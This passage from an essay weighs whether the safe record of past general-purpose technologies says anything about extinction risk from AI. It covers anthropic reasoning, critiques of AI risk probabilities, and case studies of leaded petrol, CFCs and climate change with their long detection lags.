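He illustrates the point with a man, Jacob, who tosses a coin many times to find out how biased it is. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, and never when it lands tails. This time the dog never barks. Silence is more likely when there are few heads, but Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. In the same way, someone who knows how many eruptions there were learns nothing more about their true rate from the fact that none was fatal.

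Jacob could have heard the dog bark, though, whereas we could not have observed our own extinction. Thomas deals with this difference by imagining Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. Jill studies the Earth and finds that there has been no fatal eruption, though there might have been one. Thomas argues that she should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything Jill knows about its history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either of them could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

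For technology, the disagreement is about how to compare two possible worlds. In one, each general-purpose technology has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and a civilisation survives 24 of them 79% of the time. In the other, the chance is 50%, and a civilisation survives 24 about once in 17 million attempts. Anyone who exists after the 24th technology will see a record without extinctions in either world, so on the anthropic-shadow view the record cannot distinguish the two worlds. Thomas replies that the existence of a civilisation after 24 technologies is itself strong evidence for the first world.

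Two of his other examples show when the opposite conclusion would be correct. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet when none of them has had a fatal heart attack, because he chose them for being alive. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Our position is closer to the second case, because nobody searched for a planet with survivors and then put us on it.

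Thomas has the stronger argument. A man who survives a hundred rounds of what he believed was Russian roulette should suspect that the gun is empty, even though he could not have observed any other result. Thomas claims that ordinary reasoning about chances need not depend on how many observers each outcome would produce, and he concedes that this step will be controversial. Some philosophers think that the number of observers does affect what we should believe. The older view also remains common outside philosophy. For example, the LessWrong post *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* applies it to narrowly avoided disasters such as nuclear war.

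If Thomas is right, the absence of extinctions is as much evidence about the extinction rate as a run of tails is about a coin's bias. He shows that an observer's estimate should be close to the observed frequency when there are many cases. With at most 24 cases, the estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Some critics would not use any of these estimates, whichever list or prior they are based on. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by generalising from past cases, deducing it from a model of how the world works, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three methods fail for existential risk from AI.

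Generalising works for car insurance because an insurer has data on many similar drivers, and choosing a different dataset might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. They say that existential risk from AI has no usable reference class. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct class, but they think AI is far harder to classify than even unusual events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Past global transformations and animal extinctions do not show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the main things a forecaster needs to know. The calculations for general-purpose technologies support their argument, because choosing a different reasonable list of technologies changes Laplace's estimate by a factor of five, compared with perhaps 20% for the insurer.

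Researchers can deduce the risk of an asteroid catastrophe because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

The remaining reason to accept an estimate is trust in the forecaster. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these figures and show that track records provide almost no evidence of skill with very rare events, so past accuracy is little help in choosing between the two groups. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, and another did the same but raised anything below 1% to 1%, it would take around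 a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, with a standard scoring rule, that the first was better. A forecaster who overstates tiny risks by a large factor could therefore have an excellent record.

They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers. A government that limits what people may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing models openly, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess does not meet that standard. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

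*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities for events without a clear reference class. Its main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%, while a Foreign Policy headline suggested that Russia probably wouldn't attack. The forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on the 24th. The reply also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on unstated probabilities when they say that restricting AI would increase existential risk, without saying by how much, and when they recommend policies that fit a range of estimates, without giving the range.

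The Ukraine example shows that forecasts can be useful when similar cases are few. It does not answer the point about track records, because the invasion showed within months whether those forecasts were right, while nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction. The point about ranges is stronger, because a government that wants policies suited to a range of risks needs some idea of where the range lies, even if it never publishes a figure.

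Freitas-Groff thinks that rough reference classes can supply such a range. Using all his classes together, he puts the prior chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action because of a tiny chance of an enormous loss. He also concludes that most of his classes do not support a greater than even chance of doom.

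The record of general-purpose technologies can rule out only high catastrophe rates. If each of the 24 technologies had had the 33% chance of causing extinction that Alexander assigns to AI, the chance that none of them would have done so is about 1 in 15,000. The record is therefore good evidence against the view that widely used technologies are in general that dangerous, though Alexander doesn't hold that view, because he thinks AI is different from the others. The record can't rule out low rates, because 24 technologies without a catastrophe are fully consistent with a probability of zero. Any positive lower limit has to come from a prior or from another reference class.

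Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to people who find the record comforting. If past technologies cannot justify a quantitative estimate of the danger, they cannot justify a low one either, including a base rate of roughly zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people with high estimates, because they want to restrict what others may do. That is a reasonable principle for deciding whether to ban something, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and it is less persuasive for cheap precautions that restrict hardly anyone.

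## Leaded petrol and ozone depletion

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, played a leading part in developing two of the most harmful products of the twentieth century. In 1921 he discovered that a lead compound made petrol burn more smoothly, and later that decade he led the search for a safer refrigerant, which resulted in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Lead from petrol entered people's blood all over the world, and CFCs thinned the ozone layer. Neither harm was an existential catastrophe, so the count remains zero, but both cases show that a widely used technology can do damage for a long time before anyone notices.

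Leaded petrol was made for the internal combustion engine, and CFCs were used in refrigerators and later in aerosol sprays. Refrigeration is not on Lipsey's list of 24 general-purpose technologies, but household refrigerators spread with electricity, much as vacuum cleaners did. Prompting further inventions is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, so a forecaster who counts the vacuum cleaner among the benefits of electricity should count the CFC refrigerator among its harms. That makes it hard to blame only the petrol additive and the coolant, even though people later replaced both.

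### How leaded petrol spread and ended

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and then ignites it with a spark. If the compression is too high for the fuel, some of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it. This explosion, called knock, makes a pinging sound, wastes power and can damage the engine. Higher compression gets more work from the same fuel, so knock limited engine design. Tetraethyl lead was a cheap solution. It breaks down in the cylinder into fine particles that interrupt the reactions behind the early explosion.

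The lead then left through the exhaust. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, cars emitted large amounts of soluble compounds such as lead chloride and lead bromide, which people breathed in. Children are most at risk because they absorb four to five times as much environmental lead as adults (*Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*) and their brains are still developing.

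The additive's danger to the people who made it was obvious early on. Staff at a Standard Oil refinery nicknamed one building the "looney gas building", and in 1924 dozens of workers there went to hospital after convulsions and five died. Several American cities banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales. Sales resumed after a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, though it recommended further study.

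Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist paid by the industry, did most of the further study. He found lead in the bodies of people who had little contact with cars, including villagers in Mexico. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and that lead did no harm below a threshold. For decades, few scientists outside the industry had the data to challenge him.

In the 1950s Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air and dust kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out. With the same methods, he and his colleagues later found far more lead near the surface of the oceans than in deep water, and a steep recent rise in the lead content of Greenland's snow. In 1965 he argued that the amounts of lead doctors considered normal were typical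 but far above natural levels. The people Kehoe had treated as unexposed had been exposed too. The oil industry, which had funded some of Patterson's work, withdrew its support.

Later measurements support Patterson's view. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the pre-industrial level of lead in blood at 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. It reports that a survey from 1976 to 1980 found levels above 5 in 99.8% of American children under six, and above 10 in nearly 80%. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* describes a level of 10 as about 100 times the pre-industrial one, which implies a pre-industrial level of about 0.1. On either estimate, almost no American child could have served as an unexposed comparison.

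Doctors also relied on symptoms, such as stomach pain and clumsiness, that usually appear only at 60 micrograms or more. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) therefore used 60 as its threshold for concern in the 1970s, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the teeth of children who had no symptoms and found that those with more lead did worse on intelligence tests and behaved worse at school. There was no convincing evidence of such IQ deficits before then, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*.

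The detection lag is the time between a technology's introduction and the discovery of its harm. For low-level lead it was about 57 years, counting from the introduction of leaded petrol in 1922. Much of the damage happens at levels that used to count as safe. The review of British aviation cites an estimate that a child's IQ falls by 7.4 points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but by only 2.5 more between 10 and 30. The CDC has lowered its blood lead threshold several times since the 1970s, most recently to 3.5 in 2021.

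Needleman's finding was only one reason for the phase-out. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s to reduce smog. Lead ruins these converters, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol whether or not lead harmed children.

Elsewhere the change took much longer. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a global campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, and *Potential Health Risks of Lead Exposure from Early Life through Later Life* records an agreement that year, at a summit in South Africa, to phase out lead in petrol and paint. Fuels and Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* dates the change in most of Africa to 2006. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars and stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). That was 42 years after Needleman's study and 97 years after the refinery deaths.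 Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Children's blood lead levels fall quickly after leaded petrol is phased out. Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997, when 57.8% of its children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share fell to 25.7% within a year and to 5.8% by 2006. The harm to children who had already grown up exposed to lead may be permanent.

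### What lead cost

The published estimates are hard to compare because some cover leaded petrol and others cover lead from every source, including paint, mining and battery recycling.

| Estimate | Source of the lead | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| IQ points lost by Americans alive in 2015 (McFarland and colleagues, 2022) | Petrol | 824 million |
| Premature deaths prevented each year by ending leaded petrol (UNEP) | Petrol | More than 1.2 million |
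| Deaths in 2019 (Global Burden of Disease study) | All sources | 0.90 million |
| Yearly loss of productivity from childhood exposure in low- and middle-income countries (Trasande and a colleague) | All sources | $977 billion |

*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports the figure from McFarland and colleagues. It also reports that more than 170 million Americans had childhood blood lead above the level that concerned doctors at the time. The loss averages about 2.6 IQ points per American, which is why it was hard to see. Leonardo Trasande, the economist and physician whose work is the source for the last row, says in *Lead-Based Decorative Paints* that a parent does not notice when a child loses one point, but that the loss matters across 100,000 children.

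The number of deaths is more disputed. *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the Global Burden of Disease, a long-running international effort to attribute deaths to their causes. It finds that yearly deaths from all lead exposure rose from 0.53 million in 1990 to 0.90 million in 2019, while one country after another was giving up leaded petrol. A larger and older population probably explains part of the rise, since lead kills mainly through heart disease in later life. The 1990 figure is rough, with a range of 0.31 to 0.77 million.

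In 2023, Björn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank published a higher estimate of deaths from all lead exposure. Much of the difference between the estimates depends on the share of heart disease that researchers attribute to lead. *Toxic Metals in a Green Transition* reports their view that the burden from lead often exceeds that of better-known environmental risks.

UNEP's 1.2 million is an estimate of deaths that no longer happen, while the Global Burden of Disease figure is an estimate of deaths that still do, so UNEP's can be larger even though it covers petrol alone. UNEP's figure deserves more caution because UNEP led the campaign whose success it was announcing. At 0.9 million deaths a year, lead from all sources would kill about nine million people in a decade, far fewer than the 80 million of a mass-casualty event.

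### CFCs and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, so they made refrigerators much safer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in aerosol sprays and foams.

The harm came from the same stability that made CFCs safe to have in a kitchen. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that they circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. Eventually they reach the upper stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

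Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

Nobody looked for this effect for about forty years. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic with an instrument he had invented, and concluded that they were not a hazard. His measurements prompted Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, to ask what eventually happened to the gases. Rowland and Mario Molina worked out the chlorine reaction and published it in 1974. Rowland (1995) recalls in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that he sent an early copy to Paul Crutzen, who had already studied how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and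 that Crutzen invited him to lecture on it in Stockholm that April. Crutzen, Molina and Rowland shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

CFC manufacturers objected that the theory was unproven, and in 1974 nobody had in fact observed any loss of ozone from CFCs. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 anyway, but other uses continued to grow.

The proof came from Antarctica, which the theory had not singled out. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring, and NASA's satellites then showed that the thinning covered the whole continent. Before 1979 scientists had never recorded less than 220 Dobson units of ozone. The lowest reading each year fell from 194 in 1979 to 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985, so the hole had been growing for several years before anyone reported it.

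The models had missed the Antarctic ozone hole because they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally bound up in compounds that do not attack ozone. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds of ice and acid form, and reactions on their surfaces convert those compounds into less stable ones. Sunlight breaks these apart in spring, and the chlorine they release destroys the ozone within weeks.

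Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. It originally required only a partial cut in CFCs, which later amendments turned into a phase-out. DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when substitutes were within reach. Every country has since ratified the treaty, and its administrator, the Ozone Secretariat, says they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

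### The ozone layer with and without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of a world that never regulated CFCs. Their model linked the chemistry of the atmosphere to its circulation, and they assumed that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals grew every year. In the simulation, most of the ozone layer was gone by the second half of this century, the polar holes lasted all year, and far more ultraviolet radiation reached the middle latitudes, where much of humanity lives.

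Paul Young and colleagues added plants to such a simulation in 2021. Strong ultraviolet radiation stunts plants, so in their model plants absorbed less carbon dioxide, and the carbon left in the air added to global warming. CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, warmed the simulated world further.

These simulations show what the chemicals could have done if governments and companies had gone on expanding production for decades while the ozone disappeared. They don't show what would have happened without the treaty, because some response was likely after 1985 even if the negotiations had failed. The United States had already restricted aerosols on the basis of a theory. A fairer comparison might be a world that acted ten or twenty years later, where the ozone layer would have been damaged less than in the simulations.

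Chlorine kept accumulating for years after the treaty. The deepest ozone hole on record came in 1994, when ozone fell to 73 Dobson units, and the concentration of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. By 2025 that concentration had fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The release cites the official 2022 assessment, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere.

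NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next edition's executive summary as published and the full report as due at the end of 2026. Some recent estimates of the recovery date are later than those of 2022. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and emissions from chemical feedstocks could delay recovery by up to a decade.

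The ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. Its ozone shortfall peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 an unusually strong ring of polar winds produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. The Pulse of NH quotes Newman's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. That is roughly 10 to 20% of the 10.5 million square miles it covered.

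### Crutzen's remark about bromine

Bromine also destroys ozone, much more efficiently than chlorine does. Sunlight soon breaks up its inactive compounds, so most of the bromine in the stratosphere can destroy ozone without any help from polar clouds. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) pointed out that industry might have developed its products from bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause, and he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

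His remark is a real example from chemistry of the point Bostrom makes with his hypothetical easy nuclear bomb. Midgley's team knew nothing about the stratosphere, so the properties that limited the damage played no part in their choice. The ozone layer survived partly because of this luck, which makes its survival weaker evidence of good management.

It is hard to say how much luck was involved, though. Bromine is much scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so chemists had a commercial reason to prefer chlorine. Bromine compounds did find a market in fire extinguishers and as a fumigant, and the Montreal Protocol now controls both uses. Manufacturers could have used them in refrigerators and spray cans too, but that was probably always less likely than what happened. Crutzen's remark also doesn't settle whether a global ozone hole would have threatened civilisation or only caused enormous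 numbers of cancers and crop failures.

### Correction and the detection lag

Some people will see the two cases as proof that societies correct their mistakes, and ozone is the better example. Governments agreed to act before anyone had counted deaths from the hole, they tightened the treaty as the science improved, and the cost has been modest. In November 2026 the parties gave the fund that helps poorer countries comply $695 million for three years. That is only part of the cost of replacing CFCs, but it is far smaller than the yearly losses attributed to lead. Durwood Zaelke, an environmental lawyer, calls the treaty "a hell of an agreement" in Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*.

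Leaded petrol is a much weaker example of successful control than CFCs. Lead killed workers in 1924, Patterson published his argument in 1965 and Needleman his study in 1979, yet drivers were still buying leaded petrol in 2021. Knowledge of the harm was not enough to end its use when a profitable industry could contest the evidence and no single treaty forced a change. CFCs were easier to control because a few companies made them and could sell the replacements.

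The cases also support the more worrying conclusion that a technology can do global harm for decades before anyone knows. The detection lag was about 57 years for low-level lead. For CFCs, it was about 40 years to the theory and 50 to the discovery of the ozone hole. Chance played a large part in both discoveries, since Patterson was trying to date the Earth and Lovelock was interested in how air moves around the planet. Other slow harms may still be undiscovered, and a list of known cases would omit them.

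A lag of fifty years also means that the record is incomplete for recent technologies. The internet has been in mass use for only three decades, so the absence of known slow harms on the scale of leaded petrol is weak evidence that it has none. The lag does not weaken the evidence about extinction, because nobody could overlook an extinction.

Lead and chlorine did their damage slowly enough to leave time for a remedy, and someone reassured by the record could argue that this is usually true of harms that take fifty years to discover. The argument is weaker when damage continues after its cause has stopped, as it did with CFCs, because people may already be committed to much more harm by the time they notice it. In Crutzen's scenario, in which industry used bromine instead of chlorine, the damage would have come before scientists could explain it.

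The detection lag may also be shorter now. Satellites and ground stations monitor the atmosphere far more closely than in 1974, although the Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties failed to agree in 2026 on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. The Secretariat also describes an unexplained gap between reported and observed levels of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty controls. Researchers have been looking for catastrophic risks from AI before any catastrophe has occurred, which nobody did for CFCs. That removes one cause of delay but leaves the others. Even for ozone, with a correct theory, cooperative governments and available substitutes, thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and the hole kept deepening for another seven. The case is good evidence about harms that build up over decades, but a poor guide to any that could become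 irreversible within a few years.

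## Climate change and fossil-fuel pollution

Lead and CFCs did most of their damage before governments banned them, but the damage from coal, oil and gas is still growing. Three general-purpose technologies have contributed to global warming. Steam engines burned coal, internal combustion engines burn petrol and diesel, and power stations have burned coal to generate electricity since the 1880s. No international agreement has yet brought this warming under control as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

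### Shared causes and separate trials

Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by 53% between 1750 and 2025, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026). Warming depends mainly on the total ever emitted, so a tonne from a Victorian locomotive warms the planet about as much as a tonne from a modern lorry. UNEP's rule of thumb is that five years of emissions at the current level, about 200 billion tonnes, add around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Nobody can divide the warming neatly between inventions, because some emissions belong to more than one. A coal-fired power station, for example, uses steam to generate electricity, so its emissions belong to both steam power and electricity.

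Nine of Lipsey's 24 technologies spread largely on fossil fuels: the steam engine, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, the aeroplane and mass production. Their outcomes are largely not independent, because if warming caused an existential catastrophe, all nine would count as failures. Treating them as a single case reduces the list from 24 to 16, which raises the Jeffreys estimate from 2.0% to 2.9% and the 95% upper bound from 11.7% to 17%.

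Counting cases also means assuming that each technology has its own fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, but the danger of the steam engine depended on what people invented after it. In 1850 the world emitted roughly 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. At that rate, warming the planet by a tenth of a degree would have taken a thousand years. Energy-related emissions reached 37.8 billion tonnes in 2024, mainly because later technologies created new uses for fossil fuels and economies grew around them.

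### Warming and deaths to date

From January to September 2026, global temperature averaged about 1.47°C above its 1850–1900 level, according to WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). The full-year figure will probably be higher, because El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, has been strengthening since August. Single years vary around the long-term trend, and Carrier Management (2026) puts long-term warming at 1.4°C.

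UNEP's latest annual assessment, published in October 2026, projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with further warming after that, and 2.6°C by 2100 if governments carry out their pledges. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier, but only 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges. A co-author quoted in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* attributes the worse outlook to America's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. A separate UNEP report in September put warming under current policies at roughly 2.6°C, so differences of a few tenths of a degree between projections mean little.

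Lancet Countdown's *Health Evidence to Inform Mitigation Discussions at COP31* (2026) reports that heat killed an estimated 710,000 people in 2023, a record, and attributes 71.5% of those deaths, about 508,000, to climate change. The report draws on a yearly review of climate and health by 146 researchers. To attribute the deaths, researchers compared the estimated total with the number expected at the temperatures the world would have had without human-caused warming, according to Hindustan Times' *How climate crisis is hurting India more than the world*. The 508,000 figure covers only heat, so it does not subtract the deaths from cold that warming prevented.

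Air pollution from the same fuels kills far more people. The main cause is particles less than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5), which pass through the lungs into the blood and contribute to heart disease, strokes and lung cancer. These deaths would occur even if carbon dioxide caused no warming.

Estimates of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution vary widely. They include those by the Lancet Countdown, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues (2023), and Karn Vohra and colleagues (2021). The *State of Global Air 2025* report, which HuffPost Greece's *Ατμοσφαιρική ρύπανση* summarises, covers air pollution from every source, including wildfires and household stoves.

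| Estimate | What it covers | Deaths a year | Total over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Countdown | Heat deaths due to climate change, 2023 | 0.51 million | 5 million |
| Lancet Countdown | Outdoor PM2.5 from fossil fuels | 2.78 million | 28 million |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | Outdoor PM2.5 and ozone from fossil fuels | 5.13 million | 51 million |
| Vohra and colleagues | Outdoor PM2.5 from fossil fuels, 2018 | 8.7 million | 87 million |
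| State of Global Air | All air pollution, 2023 | 7.9 million | 79 million |

Some of the differences between these estimates are trivial. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Climate change must be declared ‘global health emergency’: Lancet study*, gives 2.73 million deaths, while the Lancet Countdown's own paper has 2.78 million. Health Policy Watch's *climate change is here and its killing millions* gives 2.52 million for 2022, from the previous edition. The threefold gap between the Lancet Countdown and Vohra comes from their methods. Both teams model how much pollution people breathe and then apply a curve that relates exposure to the risk of death. Vohra's team used a steeper curve and applied it to deaths from all causes, while the Lancet Countdown counts only diseases with an established link to PM2.5. Changes in method have shifted totals before. A World Bank report in 2016 put deaths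 from air pollution at about 2.9 million, and HuffPost Greece warns against comparing that directly with today's 7.9 million, because researchers have since added diseases and improved their measurements.

The choice of curve also determines whether fossil-fuel pollution reaches the mass-casualty threshold of 80 million deaths in a decade. By the Lancet Countdown's figures, it causes about a third of that many deaths. By Vohra's, it exceeds the threshold every decade, although it is not usually called an event. Many of the dead are old or already ill, and pollution may shorten their lives by a few years rather than several decades, so comparing it with a war or plague that killed as many people would exaggerate the loss.

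### Estimates of the worst outcomes

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of warming. They defined extreme climate change as 3°C or more by 2100, not far above what UNEP now projects. In one scenario with high emissions and a growing population, about two billion people in 2070 live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C. Only about 30 million people live in such heat today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. They also warned that warming could combine with famine, war and disease, each making the others worse.

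"Climate Endgame" gives no probability of collapse or extinction. Its case rests on known mechanisms and on evidence that scientists have studied high temperatures too little, which is a reason for more research but does not show that disaster is likely. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied that the paper relied on emissions scenarios that now look implausibly high. This objection weakens its estimate that two billion people could live in extremely hot areas by 2070 more than its argument that high temperatures are understudied.

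*The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates 83 million excess deaths from climate change by 2100 in its central scenario, where warming reaches 4.1°C by that year, well above UNEP's current projection. Bressler added deaths to a standard model of the economy and climate, using published studies of how mortality changes with temperature and subtracting the deaths from cold that warming would prevent. Under the model's optimal emissions path, warming is limited to 2.4°C and the estimate falls to 9 million deaths.

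The total of 83 million deaths would slightly exceed the threshold for a mass-casualty event, but it accumulates over 80 years. Even at the end of the century, when he projects 4.6 million deaths a year, a decade's toll would be well under 1% of the world's population. He left out war, floods and crop failures, the routes to disaster that worried Kemp most. His estimate describes the middle of the range of possible outcomes and is little evidence about the worst ones.

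In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave extreme climate change a 0.01% chance over 200 years of an "infinite impact", meaning that civilisation collapses and never recovers or that everyone dies. They gave a 5% chance to a lesser outcome that could start a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. Both numbers rest on their own judgement after a review of the literature, and they offered them as a starting point for discussion. In estimating AI risk, Freitas-Groff nevertheless includes the foundation's yearly figures for various causes in a reference class of known extinction threats, alongside asteroids and bioterrorism. The weighted average for that class is about 0.005% over fifty years.

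In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe through climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. He judged from existing research that burning fossil fuels was very unlikely to set off a runaway greenhouse effect. He also concluded that even with 20°C of warming, some coasts and highlands would stay cool enough for people to survive outdoors. Most of his estimate therefore reflects mechanisms that nobody has identified, and he says his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

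Ord's estimate for climate change is about twenty times higher per century than Pamlin and Armstrong's, although they estimate the risk of nearly the same outcome. Neither estimate can be checked against past cases. But both are low, and Ord's is a hundredth of the 1 in 10 he gives for AI.

### Scoring a technology too early

Climate change makes it hard to judge a technology's record, because a technology can look safe for a century or more before its worst effects appear. A forecaster assessing the steam engine in 1900, after about a hundred years of factory use, would have seen boiler explosions and filthy air but no sign of harm to the whole planet. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees, but he expected this to take a very long time and thought a warmer climate would be welcome.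 The forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the steam engine did no global harm, but would have been wrong.

Scientists have understood the main effects of carbon dioxide for decades, but much of the harm has yet to happen. The detection lag for lead was different, because the damage was already under way and nobody had noticed. WMO describes ocean warming as irreversible over centuries to millennia. Returning to 1.5°C after overshooting it would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on that scale is possible.

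Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They call these cases censored and count each patient only for the time that patient was observed. Suppose a technology has probability p of ever causing an existential catastrophe, and a fraction f of that danger has passed. The chance that it has caused no such catastrophe so far is (1 − p)^f, so the technology counts as only a fraction f of a case.

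Counting the fossil-fuel technologies as a fraction of a case changes the estimate little for a long list. If the nine together count as a tenth of a case, the Jeffreys estimate is 3.1% instead of 2.9%. The effect is much larger for the usual list of five. If steam, electricity and the internal combustion engine together count as a tenth of a case, and computers and the internet count as half a case each, the five amount to 1.1 cases. The Jeffreys estimate then rises from 8.3% to 24%, and the upper bound from 45% to 93%. These fractions are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but a forecaster who relies on the five most familiar technologies has much less evidence than the number five suggests.

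### How reassuring the record still is

People who find the record comforting can reasonably reply that warming is very unlikely to cause human extinction. If Ord is roughly right, almost all of the existential danger from these technologies has either passed or never existed, and f should be close to 1. The count of existential catastrophes will probably still be zero in 2100, whatever the death toll.

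The reply is right about climate change, but its reassurance comes from scientific understanding rather than from the record. Physicists can estimate how hot the planet might get, physiologists know how much heat a human body can stand, and Ord's estimate draws on both. The record alone could not show that the remaining risk is small, because it is incomplete. A forecaster who wants to claim that the remaining risk from a newer technology is small needs a comparable understanding of how that technology might go wrong.

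The same technologies also saved a great many lives. In 1800 roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and today about one in 27 does. Electric pumps bring clean water, refrigerators keep vaccines usable, and trains and lorries carry food to places where the harvest has failed. Much of the improvement came from medicine and public health, but they could not have reached so many people without power and transport. Some defences against warming also depend on general-purpose technologies. WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026* (2026) reports that 136 countries had early-warning systems for several kinds of hazard in 2025, up from 56 in 2015.

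Most people would say these gains made the technologies worth having. The gains bear less directly on the chance of catastrophe, since an invention can lengthen almost everyone's life and still carry a small risk of killing everyone. They do lower that risk somewhat, because richer and healthier societies cope better with heat and failed harvests. Kemp and his colleagues worry about the opposite effect, that closely connected economies will spread a crisis from one region to others.

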